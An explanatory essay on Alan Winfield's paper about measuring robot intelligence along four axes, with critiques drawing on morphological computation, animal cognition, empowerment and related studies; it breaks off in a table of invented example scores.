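# Alan Winfield's "How Intelligent is your Intelligent Robot?": four kinds of intelligence and the problem of measuring machines

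## The question and the four kinds of intelligence

Alan Winfield is a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in England who works on robot ethics and swarm robotics, the study of how groups of simple robots can act together without a leader. On 24 December 2017 he posted a short paper, *How Intelligent is your Intelligent Robot?*, to the preprint server arXiv (Winfield, 2017). In it he asks how anyone can compare the intelligence of two robots, or of a robot and an animal. He answers that intelligence comes in at least four kinds, and that a robot can have some of one and none of another. The paper is conceptual, with no experiments, and Winfield calls its charts crude guesses.

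### From the lobster to the four kinds

The question had bothered Winfield for years. In a February blog post, *How Intelligent are Intelligent Robots?*, Winfield (2011) recalled that audiences at his talks often asked how intelligent his robot was, in a tone that suggested they might need to worry. He usually said "not very", and sometimes added that it was perhaps about as intelligent as a lobster. This answer embarrassed him, partly because he did not know how intelligent a lobster is. He also noticed that people who ask the question assume a single scale of intelligence, with humans at the top, cats above crocodiles and crocodiles above lobsters. On that scale, a robot vacuum cleaner should also have a place.

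For most of the post, Winfield looked for that scale, a single general intelligence quotient for all species that would extend from single-celled organisms to machines more intelligent than people. He had read in a news story about a proposed universal test made of interactive exercises, but he doubted it would work because nobody can tell a spider to do an exercise. Psychologists who study animals cannot instruct them either, and they use rewards instead, as *AI Evaluation* (2014) points out. A spider may be an awkward subject, but the need for interaction alone does not rule it out. Winfield then turned to anatomy: brain size relative to body size, the folding of the cortex, and the average number of connections per neuron. The last measure appealed to him because a robot with an artificial neural network also has connections to count. In the comments under the post he backed away from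 it, writing that robots and animals differ too much inside and that a fair test would have to treat both as agents and measure how they act.

Winfield ended the post by doubting the whole search, because people do not agree on what intelligence is and it may not be a single thing that an animal or robot has more or less of. He credited the second point to an anonymous reviewer of one of his papers. When a reader commented that intelligence is unlikely to be one-dimensional, he agreed completely but at that point still saw value in a simple proxy for it.

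By the next spring, more than five years before the paper appeared, Winfield had his four kinds of intelligence. A cartoonist who blogged from the Edinburgh science festival heard him list them as morphological, swarm, individual and social (radiocartoonist, 2012, *Edinburgh Science Festival 6*). By this account, he also put the most advanced robots near the bottom of a scale of animal intelligence, below cockroaches, so for a while he used both the scale and the four kinds.

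Engineers had been proposing metrics for machine intelligence for at least a decade when Winfield asked, in his 2011 post, whether robotics had any way to compare the intelligence of one robot with another, say a vacuum cleaner with a toy robot dog. As far as he knew, the answer was "a resounding no". But in August 2000 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on the subject, with the military research agency DARPA and the space agency NASA among the sponsors. The page for NIST's *2000 Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems (PerMIS'00) Workshop* lists "how to evaluate intelligence" as one of the workshop's goals. The workshop's white paper, NIST's *Measuring Performance of Systems with Autonomy*, contains a sample "Vector of Intelligence" with 25 entries, such as how far back a system's memory reaches, how far ahead it plans and how fast it responds.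 The white paper's contributors also held that designers divide a machine's intelligence between its body and its controller, and that a competition between machines can hardly separate the two shares. NIST's published agenda includes a session on measuring the intelligence of networks of many agents. Engineers were therefore discussing both bodily and collective intelligence well before Winfield named them as two of his kinds.

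The "machine intelligence quotient" (MIQ) is another proposal from before 2011. According to *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), the fuzzy-logic pioneer Lotfi Zadeh coined the term for the "smart" appliances that came onto the market from 1990, and other engineers later gave it formulas. *Development of Cost Adjusted MIQ Concept* (Ozkul and Genc, 2011) explains one version. An analyst splits a job into tasks, scores each task's difficulty, and notes whether the machine or its operator performs it. The quotient is the total difficulty minus the operator's share, which includes the effort of reading the machine's output and entering commands. A heating system that starts at the push of a button therefore scores higher than one whose owner must light the pilot and turn the valves, although both heat the same house. The scheme also covers robot work cells.

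None of this would have answered the audience. The NIST contributors admitted that they were "still in limbo" about what to measure, and they offered their 25 entries as an example, with no rule for combining them. In the workshop's proceedings, *Measuring the Performance and Intelligence of Systems*, Meystel and Messina reported that engineers and researchers were dissatisfied with the evaluation techniques they had. The machine intelligence quotient measures how much of one particular job a machine takes off its operator, so it can't compare a vacuum cleaner with a robot dog, which does a different job. Researchers had proposed metrics, but Winfield was about right if he meant only that none of them could do what he wanted.

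### Two obstacles, and a definition set aside

The 2017 paper begins with the two doubts that ended the blog post, now presented as obstacles. No satisfactory definition of intelligence applies to all animals and to robots, and intelligence is not one quantity. Winfield asks whether it might be enough to define intelligence as "doing the right thing at the right time", a phrase he had liked in 2011, or whether any definition must include learning. He then turns to the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who distilled 70 definitions into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter regard learning and adaptation as implicit in this definition, which they have also expressed as a formula.

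Winfield neither adopts nor disputes the sentence. Instead of seeking a single definition of intelligence, he proposes that embodied intelligence emerges from the interaction and integration of four distinct kinds. Embodied intelligence is the intelligence that arises from a body, its control system and its surroundings acting together. He includes the phrase "inter alia" (among other things), so the list may not be complete.

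Winfield later calls this proposal his working definition, but it defines intelligence in terms of four things that are themselves called intelligence, and it gives no independent criterion for what belongs on the list. This hardly matters for ants and people, because almost everyone agrees that they do something intelligent, but it matters a good deal for the first of the four kinds.

### What each kind covers

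**Morphological intelligence** is intelligence that comes from the body. Following the roboticists Rolf Pfeifer and Fumiya Iida, Winfield formally defines it as the physical behaviour that emerges from the interaction of body, control system and environment. Read literally, this definition covers nearly everything a robot does. His examples fit the narrower idea of useful behaviour that a body's shape and materials provide without explicit control, and he also relies on this idea when he rates robots.

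Winfield gives three examples. TecFoot, a minimal walking robot by David Buckley, needs only five motors because its legs and hips swing at their natural rhythm and store energy from one step for the next. Solarbot has two solar panels, two motors and no computer. Each panel drives the motor on the opposite side, so when more light comes from the left, the right wheel turns faster and the robot turns towards the light. The third example is a gripper made from a balloon full of coffee grounds. The soft balloon flows around an object when pressed onto it, then a pump sucks out the air, which jams the grounds together and sets the balloon hard in the shape of the object. Müller and Hoffmann, in *What Is Morphological Computation?* (2017), explain that the grains interlock with the object, friction holds it, and the membrane adds some suction where it seals against a surface. The gripper can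 pick up steel springs and raw eggs. According to Robohub, a robotics news site, its controller only has to switch the vacuum on or off, whereas a robot hand with fingers needs a model of the object and a plan for each joint.

**Swarm intelligence** is the self-organised behaviour of animals that flock, shoal or herd, or that build together as termites do. Each individual senses and communicates only locally. No "brain" ant directs the colony, and the collective behaviour emerges from many local interactions. In the laboratory, roboticists have made robot swarms flock, carry objects together, build structures and forage. Winfield treats foraging as the field's standard problem because so many practical uses resemble it. Although he does not dwell on the point, swarm intelligence differs from the other three kinds in being a property of the group, so a rating for "an ant" on this axis is a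 rating for its colony.

**Individual intelligence** is the ability to respond to stimuli by instinct and, optionally, to learn by trial and error. Animals and plants get their instincts from evolution, and robots get theirs from a designer or a program that imitates evolution. Winfield counts any kind of learning, provided that the individual does it within its own lifetime and without help from another. The simplest example in robots is obstacle avoidance. His examples of robots that learn include those that map a place while working out where they are in it, and those that use reinforcement learning, trying actions and favouring the ones that earn a reward. Because learning is optional, a creature that never learns can still have individual intelligence, which settles the question Winfield had left open about definitions.

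**Social intelligence**, for Winfield, means learning from others by imitation or instruction, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. Imitation is harder than it looks because the learner sees another body move and must work out which of its own motor commands would do the same, perhaps with limbs of another shape. Researchers call this the correspondence problem. An early experiment by Hayes and Demiris in 1994 simplified this problem. A pre-programmed robot drove through a maze while a second followed and watched its turns. The follower linked each turn with its own, slightly delayed, perception of the maze and so learned the route. Inaccurate copying can also be useful. In work by Winfield and a colleague, robots repeatedly imitated one another, and their copying errors produced new behaviours. Instruction is more demanding than imitation because the teacher has to explain a behaviour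 in symbols that both sides share, and the learner has to interpret them correctly.

### Dennett's tower and the two axes

Winfield organizes the last two kinds with a scheme from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the "Tower of Generate and Test" in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). Dennett sorts creatures by how they generate possible actions and test them. Darwinian creatures, on the ground floor, cannot adapt as individuals. They vary, and natural selection removes the failures. Skinnerian creatures try out different actions in the world and repeat those that succeed. Popperian creatures test actions in an internal model of the world, so they can reject bad ones before acting. Gregorian creatures, on the top floor, use tools, including mind tools such as language and mathematics, and so benefit from tests that others have already carried out. Each floor holds a subset of the creatures on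 the floor below.

Winfield counts the first three floors of the tower as individual intelligence and the fourth as social, but the fit is loose in places. Darwinian creatures adapt only as a lineage, over generations, and they qualify as individually intelligent only because he made learning optional. The robot that followed another through a maze learned socially in his sense, but it had neither language nor tools, so it fits poorly among the Gregorian creatures. The tower also ranks creatures from less to more capable. This is consistent with the scheme's point that no single ranking will do, because a ranking can work within one kind of intelligence without working for all of them. However, Winfield has no comparable ranking for bodies or swarms.

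He then arranges the four kinds in two pairs, with each pair at opposite ends of a line. Morphological and swarm intelligence share a vertical line, which he labels body/bodies, that runs from one body to many. Individual and social intelligence share a horizontal line, adaptation, that runs from learning alone to learning from others. An animal can score at both ends of the same line.

One body may not always be clearly distinct from many. Hein and Bongard (2026), in *Environmental resilience via morphological diversity within machines*, simulated 100 small robots made of springs, each with its own shape and neural controller, and trained them to move to the right on flat ground. Alone, the trained robots covered almost four body lengths on flat ground, but little more than two on average in 12 unfamiliar settings such as ice, sand and wind. The researchers then tied robots together in pairs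 with springy connectors and trained only the connectors. Pairs of differently shaped robots did best in the new settings, without further learning, if the connectors were loose and had been trained on such mixed pairs. Learned control contributed much to this result, so it isn't purely an example of morphological intelligence. But a tethered pair could be counted as one body with odd joints or as a very small swarm, and Winfield's vertical line doesn't determine which.

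### Can a body be intelligent?

Winfield concedes that it may seem odd to credit a body with intelligence, but he defends the idea as close to morphological computation, which Pfeifer, Iida and Gómez introduced to robot design in *Morphological computation for adaptive behavior and cognition*. On this view, a well-built body does some of the computation that a brain or controller would otherwise have to do. If springy legs save the brain some calculation, it seems reasonable to credit the body with some of the intelligence.

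Müller and Hoffmann, a philosopher and a roboticist, deny that such bodies compute anything, and the coffee gripper is one of their own test cases. By their strict criterion, a physical system works as a computer when a user can encode an abstract problem in its starting state, let the physics run, and decode the answer from the state it ends in. The gripper fails because people use it to pick up the egg, not to get an answer. The passive dynamic walker, a pair of legs with no motors, sensors or controller, fails in the same way. It walks down a gentle slope purely because of the lengths and weights of its parts. They also reject the idea that the body has taken over work from the brain. A gecko clings to a smooth wall because of the fine structure of its feet, and with other feet it would fall off however large its brain. On their account, bodies that really compute are rare. Most of the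 famous examples make control easier, and others make perception easier, like the fly's eye, where the uneven spacing of the light-sensitive cells saves the brain a step in judging distance.

Hoffmann (2025) has since restated the point in *The body is not there to compute*. According to the paper, the researcher Inman Harvey told Pfeifer after a talk that he agreed with everything in it but would call it "morphological non-computation".

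These criticisms are aimed at the word "computation", but Brock (2024), in *Intelligence as Computation*, objects to the term "morphological intelligence" itself. He argues that the layout of circuits on a chip is also a morphology, so shape cannot distinguish one kind of intelligence from another, and that the idea of a separate bodily intelligence comes from the old division between mind and body. Much of what goes by such names might simply be mechanical engineering. Brock still gives the body a role, and proposes describing intelligence as a mixture of several types of computation, including mechanical and morphological ones.

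The best reply comes from robots whose bodies do compute by the strict criterion. *Embodying Physical Computing into Soft Robots* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) surveys them. One is a four-legged walker without electronics. A small tank feeds air at constant pressure into a ring of three soft valves. Each valve inverts the signal after a delay, so the ring turns the steady input into pulses that swing the legs in turn. Another valve swaps two of the connections to send the robot backwards. A second example is an arm that identifies its load from a weighted sum of strain gauge readings, which record how the whole arm deforms as it moves. Engineers train only the weights, and the arm's own dynamics do the harder part of the computation. Müller and Hoffmann had already accepted this technique, physical reservoir computing, as true computation by a body, although Hoffmann still regards the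 examples as demonstrators and not as practical technology.

Mertan and Cheney (2024), in *No-brainer*, went further and simulated robots with no controller. They built two-dimensional robots from blocks, some of which pulse in a fixed rhythm to drive the robot while others swell or shrink when one of two signals is present. Over 3,000 generations, artificial evolution produced bodies for every possible pattern of going left or right under the four combinations of signals. The hardest rule to evolve was "exclusive or", under which a robot goes right only when exactly one signal is present. Robots that ignored both signals travelled further than those that responded. The researchers also linked five robots on paper, with the movement of one setting the signal for the next, and the group could store one bit.

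So bodies can compute, and in simulation they can even adapt their behaviour to circumstances without a controller. This gives Winfield only limited support, because the bodies that meet Wang and colleagues' criteria are not the ones he chose. Their survey excludes the passive walker and the jamming gripper because neither has any means of encoding, decoding or reprogramming. Mertan and Cheney's robots are also difficult for him to use as support, because they have a built-in response to a stimulus, which he calls individual intelligence. Solarbot's crossed wires are a reflex too, so he could equally have placed it under individual intelligence, his third kind, as under the first.

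Winfield's examples support a more modest claim, that a good body reduces the work its controller has to do, and Müller and Hoffmann agree with that entirely. Whether this counts as intelligence depends on how intelligence is defined, and Winfield chose not to define it. If intelligence is doing the right thing at the right time, the coffee gripper has some. The case is much weaker under Legg and Hutter's definition, because although the gripper copes with a wide range of objects, the person who switches on the pump sets the goal.

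## How the paper rates animals, people and robots

Winfield leaves intelligence undefined and rates it by eye on a star diagram. Each of the four kinds of intelligence has its own axis from a shared centre, and higher guesses lie further out. The four guesses form a shape, which is the intelligence graph of the animal or robot being rated. He gives no numbers and doubts even the proportions. His chart implies that a crocodile has half the individual intelligence of a person, and he wonders whether logarithmic axes, on which each step outwards multiplies the amount, would be better.

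Winfield meant the diagram to replace the single scale. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, Winfield (2018) described a talk in York where he first tried to place robots on that scale. He put a robot vacuum cleaner about level with *E. coli*, a single-celled bacterium. He found the Actroid, a robot that looks convincingly human from a distance, harder to place. He thought it was not much smarter than a washing machine, which has no obvious place on a scale of animals. He then told the audience that the scale was wrong and showed them the four axes.

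### The ratings

The table puts the ratings from the 2017 paper into words. Some of the "none" entries for robots follow from Winfield's statement that no robot in his sample scores on more than two axes.

| | Morphological | Swarm | Individual | Social | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crocodile | some | none | some | low | Crocodiles are not known to shoal or herd |
| Ant | somewhat above the crocodile | high | some | none | Complex body; simple learning; no known social learning |
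| Plant | some | low | not rated | not rated | Plants show "some elements" of swarm intelligence |
| Human | somewhat below the ant | low | very high | very high | Crowds behave a little like swarms |
| Flocking e-puck robots | none | low | very low | none | Two wheels; simple flocking; obstacle avoidance |
| E-pucks that learn and imitate | none | none | some | some | They learn by reinforcement and by watching each other |
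| Golem, an evolved robot | fair | none | low, if any | none | Artificial evolution shaped both its body and its controller |
| Mars rover | high | not discussed | not discussed | not discussed | Its linked wheels ride over rocks without explicit control |
| Driverless car | low | none | considerable | none | Tyres and suspension absorb bumps; the autopilot handles traffic |

Winfield rates animals and robots on different scales. He says the robots' levels are so low that a fair comparison would require magnifying the centre of the animals' chart. The rover's "high" rating therefore means high for a robot. He also rates the bodies of robots far below those of most organisms.

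Two of the entries fit poorly with Winfield's definitions. The built-in responses of plants should count as individual intelligence, but he gives plants no credit for them. The other entry is Golem, a robot that crawls by pushing against the floor with rods that lengthen and shorten. He can't decide whether the small neural network that coordinates the rods counts as individual intelligence or as part of the body's intelligence.

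The shape of a graph can mislead as well. If the four axes stand at right angles and straight lines join the scores, the area inside is

½ × (morphological + swarm) × (individual + social).

The imitating e-pucks score only on the individual and social axes, which lie on the same line, so their graph has no area. The flocking e-pucks also score on two axes, but these are adjacent, so their graph is a triangle. A reader who judges by size will rank the flocking robots higher only because of how Winfield arranged the axes.

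### How one robot learned from another

The only social score among the robots comes from an experiment that Erbas, Winfield and Bull reported in *Embodied Imitation-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2014). The experiment used e-pucks, which are two-wheeled robots 7 cm across. Each robot had its own square compartment, 120 cm wide, which software divided into 100 cells. The robot had to find a short path from one corner to the opposite corner, and at each step it could move in any of eight directions. It got its current cell from a tracking system.

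The robots learned by Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning. Each robot keeps a table with a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in cell s. After each move it adjusts that value:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward for the move, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value of any move in the new cell. The number α sets how far the robot adjusts, and γ makes later rewards count for less. On the physical robots, the discount depended on how long the move took. The robot usually makes the move with the highest value but occasionally makes a random one.

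The researchers then added imitation. After every ten trips to the goal, the learner watched another robot for about 30 seconds. Its camera followed the coloured skirt that the other robot wore, and its software turned the track into a series of turns and straight runs, which it stored as a path of five moves. It didn't know where in the compartment the other robot had made those moves, or whether they had helped. It had to find out by trying them in its own compartment, and it dropped a copied path as soon as its table held a better move. Each stored path had a score:

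R = (times the average Q value rose + 1) / (times the robot tried the path + 1)

The higher the score, the more often the robot tried the path again.

In Robohub's *Noisy imitation speeds up group learning* (2013), Winfield put the learning time at about 360 minutes for a robot on its own and about 60 for one that could watch a robot already programmed with the best route. Two beginners that watched each other also learned faster on average, but by less, and only when one of them happened to start well, because otherwise neither had anything worth copying. Some of the copied paths that the robots used most were miscopies, so copying errors sometimes improved on the original move.

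These results come from only four runs for each condition, because each run took about ten hours. Erbas and colleagues did many more runs in simulation, where the beginners' advantage over a lone learner disappeared with time. They also let simulated robots read each other's tables directly. A learner that read an expert's table found the best route almost at once. Two beginners reading each other's tables did no better than a robot alone, since neither table yet contained much useful information.

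The robots did learn from each other in Winfield's sense, but their designers had programmed in how to turn an observed movement into the same movement, which was easy because the two bodies were identical. The robot had to discover only where the movement was useful. The learners also did not decide when to watch. The 2017 paper describes each robot as leaving its arena from time to time to observe the other, but in the experiment people carried them. "Some" in the table is better read as "a little".

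### Two axes against three

Winfield's main finding from these ratings is that none of the robots scores on more than two axes, while all the animals in his chart (the crocodile, the ant and the human) score on at least three. He suggests this is because robotics is an immature science and because laboratories usually work on one kind of intelligence at a time. Few if any try to combine all four in one robot, which Dennett and the roboticist Rodney Brooks called building "the whole iguana".

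The second explanation still has support. A Cambridge researcher quoted by Gardner (2025) complains that roboticists often treat collective behaviour as "incidental rather than intrinsic to intelligence", and that textbooks still present the standard problem of AI as a machine alone in its world. Whatever one thinks of the count, that would explain why few robots score on the swarm or social axes.

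Winfield concludes that most robots have morphological intelligence plus one other kind, but at most three of his five examples fit this pattern. The driverless car does, as does Golem if its controller counts separately, and the rover if it has a second score. Neither set of e-pucks has a morphological score, though he names only the imitating pair as an exception.

The difference between scoring on two axes and scoring on three also depends on very small scores. The car scores on two because Winfield gives it credit for its tyres and suspension. The crocodile scores on three because of a "limited amount" of social intelligence, without which it would have two, like the car. Plants also have two by his ratings, but would have three if he had applied his own definition of individual intelligence to them. A robot that is poor at all four kinds of intelligence would beat a crocodile on this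 count, though hardly anyone would call the robot more intelligent.

Winfield did not choose the robots at random, and he says they are not a comprehensive survey. Each illustrates one or two of his kinds of intelligence, and two of the five examples are e-pucks. He mentions in the paper that many researchers were already teaching humanoid robots by demonstration, but he rated none of those robots. A humanoid with springy legs, a few reflexes and the ability to learn from a demonstration would have scored on three axes in 2017.

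In a talk at York, Winfield said that robots generally have two kinds of intelligence and animals three or sometimes four. But a listener at another of his talks wrote on the website of the engineers' institution IET that most animals, like robots, show two at most and that only people have all four. The listener may have misheard, which is easy to do when the whole contrast rests on one axis.

The paper makes a better argument from the range of things animals do. All of them must find food, escape predators and find a mate, and some also build nests, raise young or migrate. Winfield says that no robot shows even a small fraction of these skills. The list favours animals, since it includes finding a mate, which nobody builds a robot to do, and omits things some robots can do but a crocodile can't, such as driving a car. But it still shows how narrow each robot's abilities are, without relying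 on a count of axes.

### What biologists know about ants, bees and crocodiles

Winfield gave ants zero for social intelligence and crocodiles zero for swarm intelligence, but qualified both scores with "as far as we know". For ants, biologists had published contrary evidence eleven years before his paper. In some species, an ant that has found a new nest leads a single nestmate to it, a behaviour called tandem running. The follower stops often to look around and learn landmarks, and the leader waits until the follower taps it with its antennae. Franks, Podesta and colleagues (2022), in *Robotic communication with ants*, explain that this was the first animal behaviour shown to meet all the criteria for teaching. Under these criteria, the teacher changes its behaviour in front of a naive observer, at some initial disadvantage to itself, to set an example that helps the observer learn faster.

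They also tested what the follower learns, using a robot as the teacher. The robot was a pin that carried an ant's scent glands and moved slowly across an arena, and an operator paused it whenever the ant behind stopped. The researchers led 47 ants to a new nest this way and carried another 30 to the same spot with forceps. The led ants had about three times the odds of finding their way home. Some of them may have laid a scent trail, but the researchers cleaned the floor before a third of the return journeys and found no significant drop in success.

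This is close to the 1994 experiment in which one robot followed another through a maze and learned the route. If that robot showed social intelligence, so do these ants. *Differential response by tandem leaders and followers to landmark-rich and landmark-poor environments* reports that followers in one species go on to lead others along the route they were shown, and that this happened in 90% of tandem runs. However, not every follower is learning the route. In *Follower ants in a tandem pair are not always naïve*, Schultheiss, Raderschall and Narendra (2015) removed the leaders of an Australian species in mid-run, and many followers walked on to the right tree.

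Ant species also vary too much to share one graph. Tandem running occurs in species with small colonies, while species with large colonies tend to recruit by scent trails that many ants reinforce. The species with the most impressive swarms may therefore not be the ones that teach most clearly, although tandem-running ants also choose nests collectively. A fair graph for tandem-running ants would extend along all four axes, as the human graph does.

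Bumblebees, which Winfield doesn't include in his ratings, can learn from each other something that they apparently cannot work out alone. For *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) built a box of sugar solution that opened only if a bee pushed a blue tab, which earned no reward, and then a red one. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for 12 or 24 days without a trained bee to watch, and no bee opened one. With a trained partner, 5 of 15 bees learned to open the box, though only two became proficient. The task was artificial, and training the demonstrators took two days and a temporary reward under the blue tab. For an earlier study, *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning*, Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues (2023) used a simpler box that bees could open in two ways. They found that the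 technique the first bee knew spread through the colony.

The crocodile's zero for swarm intelligence is doubtful for a different reason, as crocodiles have been reported to hunt together. *Study finds crocodiles are sophisticated hunters* (2014) describes how the zoologist Vladimir Dinets collected eyewitness reports and spent more than 3,000 hours watching crocodiles and their relatives. In some of the reports, crocodiles circled a shoal of fish, tightened the circle and took turns cutting through the middle. In others, large alligators drove fish into the shallows, where smaller ones waited. Chavan and Borkar (2023), in *Observations on cooperative fishing, use of bait for hunting*, saw wild mugger crocodiles circling in a similar way in an Indian river. There were usually three at a time, and they did this fairly regularly at one site, mostly in the early morning. The water was too murky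 to see what happened below the surface.

The evidence is suggestive, but Dinets had only a handful of cases. He concedes that each one alone could have other explanations, in a passage from his paper that Creisler quotes in *Cooperative hunting in crocodilians*. Predators can gather in one place just because the food is there. *Coordinated Hunting by Cuban Boas* (Dinets, 2017) later tested whether snakes take account of one another's positions, and noted that earlier reports on reptiles had assumed coordination because the hunts looked complex. If crocodiles do coordinate, a small swarm score seems right for the circling, but taking different roles or guessing where a hidden partner is waiting sounds more like individual intelligence.

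Winfield gave a social intelligence score to the crocodile and not to the ant, although the evidence for it is weaker in crocodiles. Wilkinson, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Cold-blooded culture?*, say that very little is known about social learning in reptiles. Bearded dragons, a kind of lizard, can learn to open a door by watching another do it. All eight that saw a demonstration succeeded, and none of the control group did. Alligators look where another alligator is looking, according to the review, but this is a precondition for social learning, not an example of it. The evidence that crocodiles learn individually is stronger. Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues (2024), in *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders*, put out 2,395 toad carcasses laced with a chemical that causes nausea. Wild crocodiles soon avoided the toads but kept eating chicken.

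So ants still lead the robots, and now score on all four axes, while the crocodile could score on two, three or four. Winfield often gave a zero where he didn't know the answer, or where nobody did.

### Robots since 2017

Winfield used the driverless car as his topical example and considered it one of the most individually intelligent robots to date, even if it worked only in good weather and easy traffic. By 2025 Waymo was carrying paying passengers in several American cities without drivers, which raises the car's score for individual intelligence. The score for its body remains low because it still has four wheels, tyres and suspension.

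Robots now score higher on the social axis because engineers teach many household and humanoid robots with human demonstrations. In 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence tested such robots on cleaning tasks in homes they had not been trained in. A robot that learns from others in this way, reacts to its surroundings and has some give in its grippers scores on three axes by the standard Winfield applied to the car's tyres, so his limit of two no longer holds. But a person often gives the demonstration by steering the robot's own arms. This avoids the correspondence problem, because the recorded movements are already ones the robot can make.

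The new scores are still low compared with a person's. Robohub reported in October 2026 that humanoid robots could sprint and box, but that no robot could yet reliably do laundry from start to finish, and even folding was a challenge.

In November 2026 Robohub described an easier way to train swarm robots, which learn by trial and error in simulation and then behave reliably as physical robots. This should make swarms more capable, but it doesn't add a third kind of intelligence to the two on which Winfield's flocking e-pucks already scored.

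Morphological intelligence has changed least in the machines people use. The more inventive bodies are mostly still in laboratories. Examples include air-powered walkers without electronics and a paper-thin swimming robot from MIT powered by living muscle cells.

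## Turning the ratings into measurements

Near the end of the paper, Winfield considers how to replace his guesses with an intelligence vector, a list of four numbers, one for each kind of intelligence. He admits that this may be hopeless for all but the simplest animals. But he points out that all animals and autonomous robots must from time to time select their next action from a pool of possible ones, and the only measure he proposes is the number of actions in that pool.

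### Counting the next possible actions

Winfield raises three difficulties himself. The first is deciding what counts as one action, which could be as small as running the left motor or as large as driving to the battery charger. The second is that a body can respond passively, as when a rover's linked wheels tilt over a rock without anything selecting an action. The third is that it is unclear how to divide a swarm's flocking or foraging into separate items to count. He leaves all three open, and he doesn't explain how a single pool would yield four numbers.

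An experiment he published less than three weeks later shows how much the unit matters. Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018), in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, sent an e-puck two metres down a corridor where five other e-pucks were wandering. About twice a second, a laptop simulated roughly the next ten seconds for each of several points on a grid that the robot could head for, avoiding obstacles on the way. It marked down any choice that would bring another robot within 22 cm, and the robot took the best of the rest. The robot spent 2% of its time with another robot inside that distance, compared with 25% when it drove straight ahead and swerved around whatever its infrared sensors detected. The safer trip took 32 seconds on average instead of 20.

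On his blog, Winfield says that the robot modelled 34 next possible actions. The paper describes a grid of six by five points in one place, which makes 30, and six by three in another, which makes 18. Other units give very different counts for the same robot:

| Unit of action | Count |
|---|---|
| A setting for both wheels, if each can only go forwards, stop or go backwards | 9 |
| A setting for both wheels, if each has 21 speeds (an assumed figure) | 441 |
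| A point to head for | 34, 30 or 18 |
| A point near enough for the laptop to simulate at a typical step | about 9 |
| A ten-second plan, with 30 choices every half second | about 3.5 × 10²⁹ |
| A built-in routine used in the experiment (go straight, avoid, move to a point) | 3 |
| A whole behaviour ("reach the end of the corridor") | 1 |

The choice of unit also determines which robots get different scores. The planning robot and the reactive one have the same wheels, so they tie if the unit is a motor setting. If the unit is a point to head for, the planner scores 34 and the reactive robot scores one, which seems right. But the planner's designers chose the grid of points, and they had to limit it to what their laptop could handle. The laptop could simulate about 300 seconds of movement in each half-second cycle, enough for 30 actions of ten seconds each. A faster laptop would allow a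 finer grid and a higher score, even if the robot drove no better.

A bigger problem is that the size of the pool doesn't measure how well an agent chooses from it. A robot that picked one of the 34 actions at random would score the same as the planner, just as a chess beginner has the same 20 legal opening moves as a grandmaster.

### Counting outcomes with empowerment

Empowerment, a measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, deals with part of the unit problem because it counts distinguishable results instead of actions. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) gives the definition for a sequence of n actions:

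empowerment = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ ; Oₙ)

Here A₁ to Aₙ are the actions, and Oₙ is what the agent observes immediately after the last one. The mutual information I is the number of bits of information the actions provide about the observation. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose its actions.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains that an agent has log₂ N bits of empowerment if it can reliably bring about any of N distinguishable states, and zero bits if its actions change nothing. Suppose that the 441 motor settings in the table take the robot to only eight places that its sensors can tell apart. Its empowerment is then log₂ 8, or 3 bits, and adding more speeds would raise it only if they led somewhere new. Unreliable control lowers empowerment. A robot that can reliably turn left or right has 1 bit, but it has only about 0.53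 bits if its wheels slip and send it the wrong way one time in ten.

The empowerment value still depends on how far ahead one looks and how finely the sensors divide up the world, so a robot with a better camera can gain empowerment without acting any differently. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, describe this dependence on sensors as part of the idea, since the measure covers both an agent's control over its surroundings and its ability to sense that control. Empowerment also depends on the agent's body and environment, so it is hard to assign to one of Winfield's axes.

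Empowerment doesn't solve the chess problem either. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) points out that it measures what an agent could do, not what it does. The random robot therefore still gets the same score as the planner. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) extends the measure to several agents, each acting to increase either its own empowerment or another agent's. But the calculation still produces one number per agent, and Winfield's swarm axis needs one for the group.

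None of this measures learning from others. A more direct measure would be the learning time a robot saves by watching another. The e-puck imitation experiment recorded this, but only for one task.

### The body's share of behaviour

For bodies, *Quantifying Morphological Computation* (Zahedi and Ay, 2013) proposes two measures that don't require a passive body to select anything. Let W be the present state of the world, including the robot's body, W′ its next state, and A the controller's action. The first measure, I(W′; W | A), is how much knowing W reduces our uncertainty about W′ when we already know A. The second, I(W′; A | W), is how much knowing A reduces it when we already know W. The lower this second value is, the more of the behavior is attributed to the body and its surroundings. The motorless walker has no controller, so A adds nothing and all of its behavior is attributed to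 its body and the slope.

A stone rolling down the same slope would also get full credit, because the measures record where behaviour comes from, not whether it is useful, and they don't separate the body from the ground it stands on. A follow-up, *Quantifying Morphological Computation based on an Information Decomposition of the Sensorimotor Loop* (2015), reports that both measures matched the general intuition but gave different results, and it tries to unify them.

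Even a perfect measure might not give a robot's body one fixed score. In *Evaluating Morphological Computation in Muscle and DC-motor Driven Models of Human Hopping*, Ghazi-Zahedi, Haeufle and colleagues (2015) applied two such measures to simulated hoppers, some driven by muscles and others by electric motors. They found that the body's contribution depends on the behaviour and on the hopper's current state. A robot's score on Winfield's morphological axis would therefore have to be an average over a chosen set of activities.

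### What four numbers can rank

Suppose that someone solved all these problems and produced a vector for every robot. The scores below are invented:

| | Morphological | Swarm | Individual | Social | Total | Total with individual doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 2 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 13 |
| Robot B | 3 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 10 | 16 |
| Robot C | 6 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 11 | 12 |

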